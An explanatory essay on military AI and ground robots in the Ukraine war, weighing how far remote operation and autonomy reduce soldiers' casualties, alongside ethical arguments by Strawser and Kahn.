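# Military AI and the removal of soldiers from the line of fire: gains and risks

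## What AI does in combat and how it can take people out of danger

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks in war that used to require a person's eyes or judgement. It recognises vehicles in drone video, steers aircraft, ranks possible targets and predicts when an engine will fail. Armed forces use it in weapons, unarmed vehicles and headquarters computers. They have several motives, including cost, but they often defend the technology in public on the grounds that a machine can go where a soldier would probably die and can react faster than a soldier can think.

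Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines can do many of the tasks in which soldiers now risk their lives.
2. Handing those tasks to machines lowers casualties.
3. AI lets the machines act faster, and lets fewer people run them.
4. These gains outweigh the risks that come with them.

Armed forces should adopt military AI. Anthony Pfaff, a research professor at the US Army War College, made most of the case for this in Communications of the ACM, arguing that autonomous weapons can save soldiers' lives, can even keep them off the battlefield, and may end some wars sooner because decisions come faster. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* summarises US Army guidance of 1 October 2026, which calls for faster fielding by fiscal year 2028 of autonomous systems for reconnaissance, resupply by boat, firing on targets,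 and breaching, which means opening a path through minefields and obstacles, often under fire.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims, which the next section compares with the record of the war in Ukraine. Premise 2 is also ambiguous about whose casualties fall. An army that shields its own soldiers may shift the danger to civilians, a problem covered in the section on the duty to protect soldiers. The section on the military value and dangers of speed examines premise 3. Most of the dispute is about premise 4, which three sections address: one on machines that fail in unfamiliar conditions, one on human judgement, and one on whether leaders use force more readily when few of their own soldiers will die.

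### Distance, autonomy and decision support

"AI" is too broad a term for testing claims about its benefits and risks in combat. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a group of philosophers and engineers (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that an objection to one type of military system often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. The same is true of benefits. Armies have three different ways of taking people out of danger, and only some of them need AI.

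In remote operation, a person steers the machine and decides when it fires, but sits somewhere else. Distance alone lowers the soldier's exposure, meaning the time spent where enemy fire can reach, weighted by the chance of being hit, so no AI is necessary. However, remote operation depends on a link that the enemy may be able to jam, and it usually requires at least one operator for every machine. The operator can also still be in danger. A pilot who flies an FPV drone (a small first-person-view drone, steered through its own camera and often crashed into the target) may sit in a cellar that enemy artillery can hit.

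Autonomy removes the need for a constant link or operator. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Wood and colleagues use "last mile" autonomy for two limited arrangements. In one, the weapon makes the final choice of target within tight limits set beforehand. In the other, a fail-safe takes over when jamming cuts the link. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module for the second. Under full-mission autonomy, the most extensive form, the machine receives a broad goal and works out its own plan of attack. Developers of combat aircraft such as Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat are working towards this, though they mostly intend the aircraft to follow a human pilot as a subordinate wingman. The German firm Helsing's Centaur software has flown a Gripen fighter in a mock air battle against a piloted fighter, with a person on board the Gripen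 to supervise.

A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or plans for people to approve. Armies have had such systems since the 1970s. The first were decision trees that experts wrote by hand, but developers now train the systems on data. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors and social media posts, and picks out objects such as vehicles. The company says it also alerts staff when conditions they have set are met. Such software saves staff and time, but does not by itself bring anyone back from the front. It affects casualties indirectly, because a smaller headquarters gives the enemy less to hit and a quicker strike on an enemy gun may come before the gun fires again.

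Pfaff's list of advantages mixes those of remote operation with those of autonomy. Remote operation already provides the distance that lets soldiers stay off the battlefield. His point that machines do not get angry, tired or vengeful applies only to autonomous weapons, because a remote drone pilot can be all three.

### One attack through the kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. Suppose an enemy armoured vehicle is standing in a tree line a few kilometres behind the front, and an infantry battalion wants to destroy it.

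First someone has to find the vehicle. Without machines, a patrol creeps forward until someone can see it, and is within reach of mortars and mines all the way there and back. With remote operation, a pilot sends a camera drone instead. Decision-support software can scan many video feeds and flag whatever resembles a vehicle, while one analyst can watch only a few feeds with care. An autonomous drone can fly the search pattern without a pilot.

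The battalion must then confirm that the shape among the trees is an enemy vehicle, not a decoy or a farmer's tractor, and track it if it moves. Image-recognition software can suggest a label and follow the object across the screen, but the label may be wrong.

Next, a commander decides whether to attack, weighing the vehicle's military value, who else is near it and which weapon to use. Remote operation changes this step little, though the commander has a better view and may have more time, since no patrol is waiting in danger for an answer. A decision-support system may match the target with the nearest available weapon and propose a plan, so the commander approves a plan instead of making one. An autonomous weapon changes this step most, because the commander decides earlier and in more general terms (this area, this kind of target, for this long) and the software picks the particular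 vehicle after launch. According to Anews's report on the November 2026 weapons talks in Geneva, the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely what it will hit, or when and where.

A missile team on foot would have to get within sight of the vehicle to attack it, whereas an FPV drone pilot can stay out of sight. The last few hundred metres are still difficult for the pilot, because the drone drops low, where trees and hills block the signal, and comes close to any jammer on the vehicle. The usual remedy is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks the vehicle on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the video cuts out. Afterwards, another drone films the result so that no soldier has to go and check on foot, and software can compare images from before and after the attack.

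Nearly all of the reduction in soldiers' exposure in this example comes from their greater distance when the battalion finds and attacks the vehicle. AI makes the drone more likely to arrive and shortens the time between finding the vehicle and attacking it. But keeping soldiers at a distance can also depend on AI. Where jamming is too heavy for a remotely operated drone to get through, the realistic alternative to terminal guidance may be the missile team.

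### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* when they must approve each attack, and *on the loop* when they supervise the weapon and can stop it. If the person does nothing, a weapon with someone in the loop does not attack, while one with someone on the loop goes ahead.

American officials use different terms, taken from the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous if the operator chose the target. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but is designed to let the operator stop an engagement (a single use of the weapon against a target) before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s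 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous and "on the loop" with operator-supervised. American policy does not require a person in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though many people believe it does.

The distinction between the categories can become unclear during an attack. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts them down one at a time, the directive does not make clear whether a person selected those targets.

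### One weapon, several modes

Many weapons can work in more than one of these ways, depending on what people permit them to do. Anduril, an American defence company, builds the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. The company has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

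For Just Security, whether the Altius is an autonomous weapon depends on the choice to let it act as well as on its technical capacity. By contrast, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons told delegates in September 2026 that the group's working description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a weapon could fit the description even if a person approves every shot. The mode used in an attack determines how much a person decided, but capability also matters for future wars, because an army may be able to change the mode with a new order or a software update.

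Outsiders can seldom tell whether an army used a weapon autonomously or under an operator's control. According to a 2021 UN report, forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, as autonomous, but this is one side's account of its enemy's weapon.

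Most drones are not autonomous weapons, and some autonomous weapons contain nothing that people would now call AI. The American Phalanx gun, which navies use to protect ships, has been able to track and shoot at incoming missiles since the 1970s using radar and fixed rules. Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, loiters over an area and dives on any enemy radar that transmits. Some definitions would include land mines, but the American directive excludes them, along with unarmed vehicles. An unarmed robot that carries water to a trench or brings a wounded soldier back from one can reduce soldiers' exposure to danger without raising the question of who decides to kill.

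### From the Goliath to the ground robot

Remote control in war is older than the digital computer. In the Second World War, the German army used the Goliath, a knee-high tracked vehicle full of explosive. A soldier under cover steered it through a trailing cable and detonated it beneath a tank or against a bunker. The Soviet Union had radio-controlled tanks. Like their successors today, these machines crossed the last, most dangerous stretch of ground in place of a soldier.

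The United States armed its Predator drone in 2001, and its crews could then attack from a control station on another continent, where enemy fire could hardly reach them. On the ground, bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan sent small tracked robots such as the PackBot and the TALON to inspect roadside bombs. People controlled both the drones and the robots.

Autonomous weapons developed largely separately from remotely operated ones, and their purpose was speed. An incoming missile leaves a ship's crew only seconds to respond, so the designers of guns like the Phalanx let them fire automatically, while the crew stayed on the ship. In Ukraine, remote operation and autonomy are now being combined. Both armies rely on small remotely operated drones and jam each other's links, so developers have added autonomy for when the link fails. Ground robots are also in use at the front, most of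 them still remotely operated.

### The main positions

Military advocates argue that forces that do not automate will be too slow and too expensive. When US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that select and attack people, and restricts the rest, according to Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots make similar demands in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), calling for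 binding prohibitions on some autonomous weapons and controls on others. These demands concern weapons that choose their own targets. They would not restrict remotely operated drones or supply robots, so much of the benefit described in premises 1 and 2 would remain.

Ethicists disagree about autonomous weapons. Pfaff thinks that, properly used, they could make war less risky for everyone, while the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that when such a weapon commits an atrocity, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Nathan Wood, the lead author of *Stop Saying "AI"*, has argued that in some circumstances autonomous weapons are likely to be morally and legally better than the alternatives, but he told Communications of the ACM that one of the largest dangers is that people come to rely on AI too much and become less careful in using force.

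## How far machines have reduced soldiers' exposure

The first two premises of the argument hold that machines can take over dangerous tasks and that casualties fall when they do. A short formula helps to test them. For any one kind of task, such as carrying supplies to a trench:

*expected casualties = missions × people exposed per mission × chance of a casualty per person*

A casualty is someone killed or wounded. The people exposed include everyone the mission brings within reach of enemy fire, including a robot's operators. The operators should be much less likely to become casualties than a soldier on the track.

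The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a battalion makes 100 supply trips a month, and two soldiers go on each trip, each with a 1% risk of death or injury. The expected number of casualties is 100 × 2 × 0.01 = 2 a month. Robots then take over 90 of the trips. Each robot trip needs three operators, who work from a shelter farther back at a risk of 0.1% each. The robot trips add 90 × 3 × 0.001 = 0.27 expected casualties, and the ten trips that soldiers still make add 10 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.2. The new total is 0.47 a month, less than a quarter of the original two.

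The commander then orders more deliveries, because most no longer put anyone on the road. Trips rise to 300 a month, and soldiers still make ten of them. The operators' part grows to 290 × 3 × 0.001 = 0.87, and the total to 1.07.

| Invented case | Trips by soldiers | Trips by robot | Casualties on the road | Casualties among operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers make every trip | 100 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
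| Robots take 90 trips | 10 | 90 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Trips rise to 300 | 10 | 290 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 1.07 |

So part of the reduction in risk is lost when commanders order more missions because each one is less dangerous. The extra missions may still be worthwhile, since the soldiers in the trench now receive three times the supplies. If the enemy found a way to raise the operators' risk in this example from 0.1% to about 0.7%, a robot trip would endanger people as much as a crewed one.

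Only the first term of the formula is well documented for the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's government publishes how many missions ground robots carry out each month, but it seldom releases any casualty figures.

### Supply and evacuation in Ukraine

Trucks can bring food, water and ammunition to distribution points in the rear. From there, pickups and then motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles carry the loads forward, and soldiers take them the last stretch on foot. Enemy drones watch the whole way. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, writes that supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the zone that drones cover, and that some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Ground robots work mainly on the last stretch. According to Konyk (2026), in *Ukrainian forces have carried out over 66,000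 missions using ground robotic systems*, they can carry about 200 to 300 kilograms.

Ukrainian units recorded more than 100,000 robot missions between the start of 2026 and 20 August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). The monthly count rose from 7,511 in January to almost 20,000 in July. It reached 31,398 in October, again mostly supply runs and evacuations, according to ministry data in the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Наземні роботи Сил оборони вперше виконали понад 30 тисяч місій за місяць* (2026).

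Some of this growth may come from better record-keeping. Units log their missions in DELTA, the army's battlefield-management software. Each verified mission earns the unit points it can exchange for equipment, as ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) explains, so units have a good reason to report every trip. The number of units using ground robots also rose from 117 in January to 230 in May, while monthly missions per unit went from about 64 to 61. The increase between those months therefore came from robots (or the reporting of them) spreading to more units, as the average unit ran no more missions than before.

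Accounts conflict over what the robots were doing. The Deccan Herald reported that in March 2026 the Ukrainian army carried out more than 9,000 missions with ground vehicles "equipped with explosives, machine guns or other weapons like rockets", up from 2,900 in November 2025. That would mean about 300 missions by armed robots a day. But both numbers appear in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026), which describes the missions as "combat and logistical" without giving the number of combat missions. In August the ministry included March's 9,072 missions in a series it called "logistics and evacuation".

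The August label is much closer to the truth. In Defence Industry Europe's *Armed Forces of Ukraine reports over 7,000 ground robotic system missions* (2026), the ministry says that logistics made up most of January's missions. The 3rd Assault Brigade, which earned the most points for robot missions in March, uses only 2% of its robot tasks for combat, and Bidochko puts supply and evacuation at about 95%. The ministry also counted nearly 168,000 "logistical" missions up to mid-October, roughly the sum of its monthly totals for all missions. The Deccan Herald seems to have mistaken a count of all robot missions for a count of armed ones. If the brigade's 2% held for the whole army, it would have run about 180 combat missions in March, though other brigades may well differ.

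Supply missions greatly outnumbered evacuations, at least at first. Officials verified 4,300 supply missions and about 60 evacuations in two weeks of December 2025, according to ArmyInform.

It is harder to say how many of these missions replaced a trip by soldiers. The ministry describes all of them as carried out in place of personnel, and calls each one "lives potentially saved". But some were deliveries that nobody would have made on foot, like the extra 200 in the invented example. Others probably replaced a drone flight, because heavy aerial drones already bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some forward positions. Counting missions can also understate the number of soldiers' trips avoided. If a soldier can carry 25 kilograms besides his own kit, a robot carrying 250 kilograms does the work of ten people.

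Figures from individual units are more useful because they show what share of the work robots have taken over. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90% of deliveries, according to Bidochko. The 3rd Assault Brigade moved 30 tons by robot in January 2025 and was moving 300 tons a month a year later. It reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. An article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy West Point, puts the robots' share of that brigade's supply work at 80%. These figures come from the units themselves, which are among the army's heaviest users of robots. Still, where robots make four out of five deliveries, far fewer soldiers must be walking the route.

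Evacuating a casualty by robot spares the stretcher team but still exposes the casualty. In March 2026, commanders near Pokrovsk judged a route too heavily mined and too exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a Bizon robot about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a wounded soldier. The trip took twelve hours. An FPV drone hit the robot and the operators lost contact with it for a while, but the soldier survived.

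Bidochko also describes the rescue of a soldier who had spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. His comrades lost six robots trying to reach him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. In the article for the Modern War Institute, which probably describes the same rescue, the robot drives 64 kilometres into Russian-held territory. Bidochko's version, in which 64 kilometres is the length of the mission, fits the range of these vehicles better. Ground robots are slow and conspicuous, while people on foot can hide, so the loss of six robots doesn't mean that six out of seven rescue teams would have died on the same route. But even if each member of a four-person team faced only a 10% risk of becoming a casualty on each attempt, three attempts would mean 1.2 expected casualties (4 × 3 × 0.1) to rescue one man.

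Ground robots reduce soldiers' exposure only until the robots are destroyed. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports a Ukrainian claim that such losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs. If true, this is evidence that robots had been keeping Russian soldiers off the road too. But it is one army's claim about its enemy, and the figure of over 4,000 hits in 2026 is doubtful because the Ukrainian General Staff's own count of Russian ground robots, which goes back to 2022, stood at only 3,213 on 23 November.

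### The estimate of 30% fewer losses

Writers most often say that the robots reduce casualties by 30%. The figure dates from October 2024, when the Ukrainian news site NV cited an unnamed source in the General Staff. According to Defence Redefined's account of the NV story, the armed forces' Central Research Institute had run a simulation in which robotic systems cut a unit's personnel losses by up to 30%. The source said that events at the front had already confirmed this, but the account includes no frontline data.

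Others have repeated the figure with different meanings. Charter 97's *The Ukrainian forces are using robotized military equipment at the front* (2024) describes losses as falling "almost threefold" in one line, by almost a third in another, and *to* 30% in a later one, which would be a 70% reduction. The Modern War Institute article presents the reduction as already achieved, stating that robotic platforms "have reduced personnel casualties by up to 30 percent". Bidochko is more careful, presenting the figure as a modeled upper limit for units that robots support, provided those units use them systematically.

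Her reading is right. Ukrainian industry delivered about 2,000 ground robots in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. Few units can therefore have been using them systematically when the General Staff source spoke of confirmation. At most, some units may have seen results consistent with the simulation.

The estimate is not absurd, however. In the invented example, robots cut the casualties from supply trips by about three quarters. The same reduction would lower a unit's total casualties by roughly 30% if supply and evacuation trips caused two fifths of them, but by less than 8% if those trips caused only a tenth. The result depends heavily on this share, which none of the accounts of the simulation gives.

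There does not seem to be a published measurement of how far machines have reduced soldiers' exposure. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* calls ground robots "rather effective" based on soldiers' accounts, and a soldier who gave her name as Athena told KATC (2026) that they had made her work safer. Soldiers like her know whether they still have to walk a particular route, but they are less able to judge how casualties have changed across a brigade.

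Measuring the effect would require comparing the change in units' casualties after they received robots with the change in similar units without them. This would be difficult even with full access to the records, because the units with the most robots are probably better led and supplied, so their losses might have fallen anyway. Robots have also spread while enemy drones have made the area behind the front more dangerous, so a unit's losses could rise despite its robots. The necessary figures are also mostly secret. When President Zelensky said in December 2024 that Ukraine had lost 43,000 soldiers on the battlefield, the newspaper that reported it called the statement rare.

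A similar figure is often quoted from a plan by Ukraine's Third Army Corps, but it refers to posts, not casualty rates. The corps wants unmanned systems to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Mint. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, says that infantry now does only about 10% of the tasks it did before drones dominated the battlefield. Two years earlier, a deputy minister had projected an even larger reduction, saying that a stretch of trench needing about 70 people might need only 30 with the help of robots and drones (Myshakova, 2024). The concept was then in trials on training grounds.

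Even if the corps meets its target, casualties may not fall by a third. That would happen only if the posts it took over were as dangerous as the average one and the remaining soldiers faced no more danger than before. Many of the posts may already be empty. In *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026), commanders describe front-line units at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. A robot that fills a vacant post may protect the soldiers on either side of it, but it does not remove anyone from the front.

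### Assaults without infantry

Attacking a defended position is among the most dangerous things infantry does, so a robot that could do it would save many people per mission. Ukraine has tried using robots for such attacks several times, with mixed results.

The first widely known attempt to replace infantry with machines in an assault took place in late 2024 near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, when the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions with ground robots and FPV drones. Its spokesman, Volodymyr Dehtiarov, said on television that the brigade had used "dozens of units of robotic and unmanned equipment", including ground vehicles with machine guns, while surveillance drones flew overhead. The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* (2024) reports that the attack succeeded, but the claim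 comes from the brigade, and Dehtiarov gave no date for the attack.

A few months later such operations were still the exception, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (2025). A commander in another brigade described a mission in which a robot got stuck in mud and his unit sent a second robot with a winch to pull it out. Russian forces destroyed the second robot, but the first got away.

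Two later operations are more informative because they can be roughly compared with what soldiers had done before. In the summer of 2025, the Ukrainians took a trench that they had already lost men trying to storm, according to the officer in command. The attack ended with two Russian soldiers surrendering to robots. The second operation followed an August 2024 raid in which Ukrainian commandos crossed the Black Sea to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, fought there and withdrew. When Ukrainian forces attacked the spit again in July 2026, an uncrewed boat put a robot with a machine gun ashore and no soldiers landed. The two raids were not the same mission, as the commandos had also destroyed equipment.

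Distance can also protect soldiers who carry out an assault. In February 2026 Russian soldiers were using a thick-walled school in Kupiansk to store ammunition and shelter a drone team, and had covered the windows with nets to keep out drones. A unit of the Khartiia Corps sent ground robots through a snowstorm at night. One fired thermobaric rockets, whose blast is most destructive in enclosed spaces, and two others drove up to or into the building and exploded. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach, who planned the attack, told the Deccan Herald that the school collapsed on at least nine Russian soldiers, and that the drivers and drone pilots had worked from a city far from the front, using relays for the video and radio commands.

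A much larger attack failed near Lyman in late October 2026. Ukrainian forces reportedly sent 28 ground robots towards the Russian lines. Eighteen carried two single-shot grenade launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival, according to a Russian channel summarised in Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026). The Russians apparently spotted the robots from far away and stopped them, mostly with FPV drones. Axe (2026), in *Роботи замість піхоти* ("Robots instead of infantry"), calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind, and notes that the Russian video does not show whether any robot got close enough to fire at the Russian positions. "Confirmed" is too strong, because the footage and vehicle count come from Russian sources and the Ukrainian command had not commented by 6 November. It is also unclear whether Ukrainian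 infantry took part.

If no infantry took part in the attack, Ukraine lost some vehicles and, as far as anyone has reported, no lives. Axe therefore thinks the defeat matters little, as some models cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars and the next 28 might get through. But a commander who loses 28 robots still has to take the position, and if the robots keep failing, infantry may have to do it.

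Robots had done better earlier in the year. The Third Army Corps says that during an operation called Vivaldi, operators fired grenade launchers from robots at Russian positions and then blew up the robots inside the fortifications. Heavy drones also carried some robots over the front line. But comparing successes with failures is risky because each army publishes the videos in which its side wins. Reports of the successes come mainly from Ukrainian units, and the story of the 28 robots from Russian ones. A failed attack that neither side filmed would probably leave no public record.

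### The people still in danger

Machines rarely clear trenches, and when they do, soldiers still have to go in afterwards to hold the ground, or at least to change the robots' batteries. Most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy finds and destroys them, according to the Deccan Herald. The 3rd Assault Brigade kept a robot in one fighting position for over a month, where it shielded the infantry from repeated attacks, but people presumably have to visit a robot that stays in place that long.

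Robots also need mechanics. Ukrainian brigades attach workshops of ten to twelve people to their drone battalions, close enough to the front to return a robot to service within hours. These workshops have plenty of work, since one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day in late 2025, according to an interview with its supplier. Mechanics therefore belong among the people exposed in the formula, although each of them supports many missions.

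A slow machine can prolong the exposure of the people around it. Jorge Rivero, who wrote the Modern War Institute article, drove a TALON bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. On one mission he spent nearly forty minutes steering it down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb, because none of its four cameras showed clearly what was in front of the tracks. His team and the soldiers guarding it sat exposed all that time. The robot also often lost its connection behind buildings and in ditches. This was the team's most common reason for failure, and the team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand. Using the robot was probably still safer than going on foot every time, but a count of robot missions would include those the team leader had to finish.

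The main danger to Ukraine's drone and robot operators is that Russia hunts them. In August 2024 Russia set up the Rubikon centre to develop unmanned systems and spread good tactics, and gave it combat units. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), these units typically attack drone teams and logistics targets farther behind the front than ordinary Russian drone units do. Rubikon had about 1,450 people in March 2025 and about 5,000 a year later. Russia hunts operators because "it's easy to replace a drone, but it's hard to replace a drone pilot," as a Ukrainian operator says in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025).

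Rubikon thus raises the risk per operator, which strongly affected the result in the invented example. There are no public casualty figures for operators from which to calculate this risk. The consequences can also affect the infantry. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, brigades near Kostiantynivka blamed Rubikon for some Russian advances, because they could no longer supply their infantry and drone teams in certain places and so could not hold their positions. The institute adds that Rubikon has had to lower its standards to grow, which may limit the damage it does.

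Operators' exposure depends largely on how far away they can sit. Manufacturers designed many early ground robots for a control range of two to five kilometres, which keeps the operator within reach of enemy artillery and drones. Satellite links and relays allow much greater distances, as in the attack on the school in Kupiansk. Jamming can force an operator to move closer to regain contact.

The formula leaves out psychological harm. Artillery crews rarely see the people they kill, while a drone pilot may watch a person for some time before the attack and see the body afterwards. When the school in Kupiansk collapsed, one Russian soldier managed to crawl out, and a Ukrainian pilot killed him with an exploding drone that had accompanied the robots. Researchers have found symptoms of post-traumatic stress in a minority of the American crew members who flew armed drones over Afghanistan and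 Iraq, although many of them worked on another continent, in no physical danger. Ukrainian pilots may have to cope with the same images while Russian units are hunting them. It is unclear how many will suffer lasting harm. Infantry combat also does severe psychological damage, so moving people from trenches to drone teams could still reduce the total harm.

### How much of the gain comes from AI

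Nearly all the machines used so far have been remotely operated. Bidochko quotes the chief executive of Ark Robotics, a robot maker, who estimates that at most 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most machines called autonomous follow a preset route or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. The General Staff's source for the 30% figure was also talking about remotely controlled supply vehicles. Dehtiarov, the spokesman for Khartiia, said of the later robot attacks that "nothing fundamentally new has appeared" apart from new tactics.

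The 1% figure is a single executive's estimate, and it counts systems rather than missions or casualties avoided, so it does not show how much of the saving is due to AI. It also leaves out machines in which AI helps a person who remains in control. According to the Lowy Institute, the Ukrainian company DevDroid has given its ground robots software that detects people and movement at longer range and alerts the operator. The robot that landed on the Kinburn Spit had an AI-assisted targeting system on its machine gun. Terminal guidance is another example. These aids can be useful without making a machine "truly autonomous", and some missions might have failed without them.

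In the invented example, remote operation alone cut expected casualties from 2 to 0.47. Suppose that better software now lets one operator do the work of three. Expected casualties among operators fall from 0.27 to 0.09, and the total falls to 0.29. AI then accounts for 0.18 of the overall reduction of 1.71, or roughly a tenth. When robots make 290 trips, the same software prevents more casualties, reducing the total from 1.07 to 0.49. AI that reduces the number of operators needed therefore matters most to an army with a large fleet, and Ukraine's fleet is growing fast.

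AI might also help with the ten trips that soldiers still make, perhaps because robots lose their connection on that route. If software could bring a robot through without a link, with three operators controlling it as before for the rest of the journey, the expected casualties from those trips would fall from 0.2 to 0.03. This reduction is similar in size to the one from using fewer operators, but it would benefit the soldiers in the greatest danger. The section on brittle behaviour discusses whether current software is reliable enough for this.

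Developers in Ukraine seem to be working on roughly these problems. Bidochko lists the Kyiv School of Economics Institute's near-term priorities as switching automatically between communication channels, navigating without GPS, and automating routine tasks such as route planning and loading. A supply robot that could do all of this would spare more operators and soldiers on foot from danger, and it would not need to choose targets.

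## The duty to protect soldiers and the risk passed to civilians

In the Ukrainian brigades that use robots most, far fewer soldiers now carry supplies through the area that enemy drones watch. A commander there who sends someone on foot when a working robot is available seems to be doing something wrong. The philosopher Bradley Strawser used that intuition to argue that armies sometimes have a duty to use uncrewed weapons. Some critics worry about enemy soldiers who can no longer hit back, while others worry that civilians may face the danger that soldiers have escaped.

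### Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk

Strawser (2010), in *Moral predators*, considers remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is wrong to order someone to risk death for a good end if a safer method would achieve that end equally well.
2. A drone pilot on the ground runs far less risk than a pilot in the air.
3. In some missions, a drone can do the job as well as a crewed aircraft.
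4. A force fighting for a just cause therefore has a duty to use drones in those missions.

Strawser calls premise 1 the principle of unnecessary risk. It also applies outside war, so a fire chief who could put out a blaze equally well from the street should not send a crew onto the roof. Strawser concludes that, other things being equal, using drones "is, in fact, obligatory" (quoted in *The Moral Case for Drones*, 2012), whereas the usual defence is only that armies may use them.

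The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Strawser puts aside doubts about whether drones perform as well as crewed aircraft, because he is asking whether drones are wrong in principle. For ground robots in Ukraine, the answer depends on the task. The duty applies to a supply run if the robot usually arrives. It would not have applied to the failed robot assault near Lyman, because a commander who needed that position could not have called the robots an equal substitute for infantry.

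Many missions fall between these two. If soldiers would succeed 95% of the time and a robot 85%, sending the soldiers raises the chance of success, so the risk to them is no longer unnecessary in Strawser's sense. But ten percentage points on a minor raid are hardly worth several lives, so the commander still has to weigh the mission against the risk to the soldiers, as commanders did before they had robots. Budgets are also limited, and an army that buys robots for one brigade may leave another short of shells. The safest method for a single mission may therefore not protect the most soldiers overall.

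"Equally well" must also cover the treatment of civilians. A weapon that keeps its crew safe but hits more bystanders is a worse means to the same end, and nobody has a duty to use it. Strawser thinks drones pass this test, and *The Moral Case for Drones* reports his argument that they kill fewer innocent civilians than other forms of attack. Whether they do depends on the drone and the people who use it.

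Strawser's argument depends just as heavily on the cause, because its principle applies to orders to accomplish something good. An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2016) points out that the obligation to take soldiers out of danger seems less compelling when their objective is unjust. A commander in a war of aggression ought to call off the attack, and carrying it out by remote control does not make it any better. He may still owe it to his conscripts not to waste their lives, but Strawser's argument does not permit him to kill from a safe distance. Nearly every government says that its cause is just, so both sides in a war will probably claim the duty and buy drones.

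Strawser's argument requires only remote operation, and extending it to AI makes premise 3 harder to satisfy. Terminal guidance would have to be about as reliable as the pilot at hitting the vehicle the pilot marked. An autonomous weapon would also have to choose its targets as well as a person would, including deciding when not to attack.

### Kahn's paradox

Paul Kahn (2002), in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*, starts instead by asking why soldiers may kill one another at all, when the enemy soldier is often a conscript who has committed no crime and had little say in the war. He answers that each soldier threatens the other, so each may fight back in self-defence, whichever side has the better cause.

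If one side then finds a way to fight without risk, its soldiers can no longer claim to kill in self-defence, because the people they kill cannot hurt them. Their position resembles that of police officers, who may use deadly force only against particular people because of what those people have done or are about to do. Most enemy conscripts would not meet that standard. An army has good reason to protect its soldiers, but if it protects them completely, they lose their justification for killing. Kahn also expects an enemy who cannot reach the soldiers to look for other targets, which may include the civilians at home.

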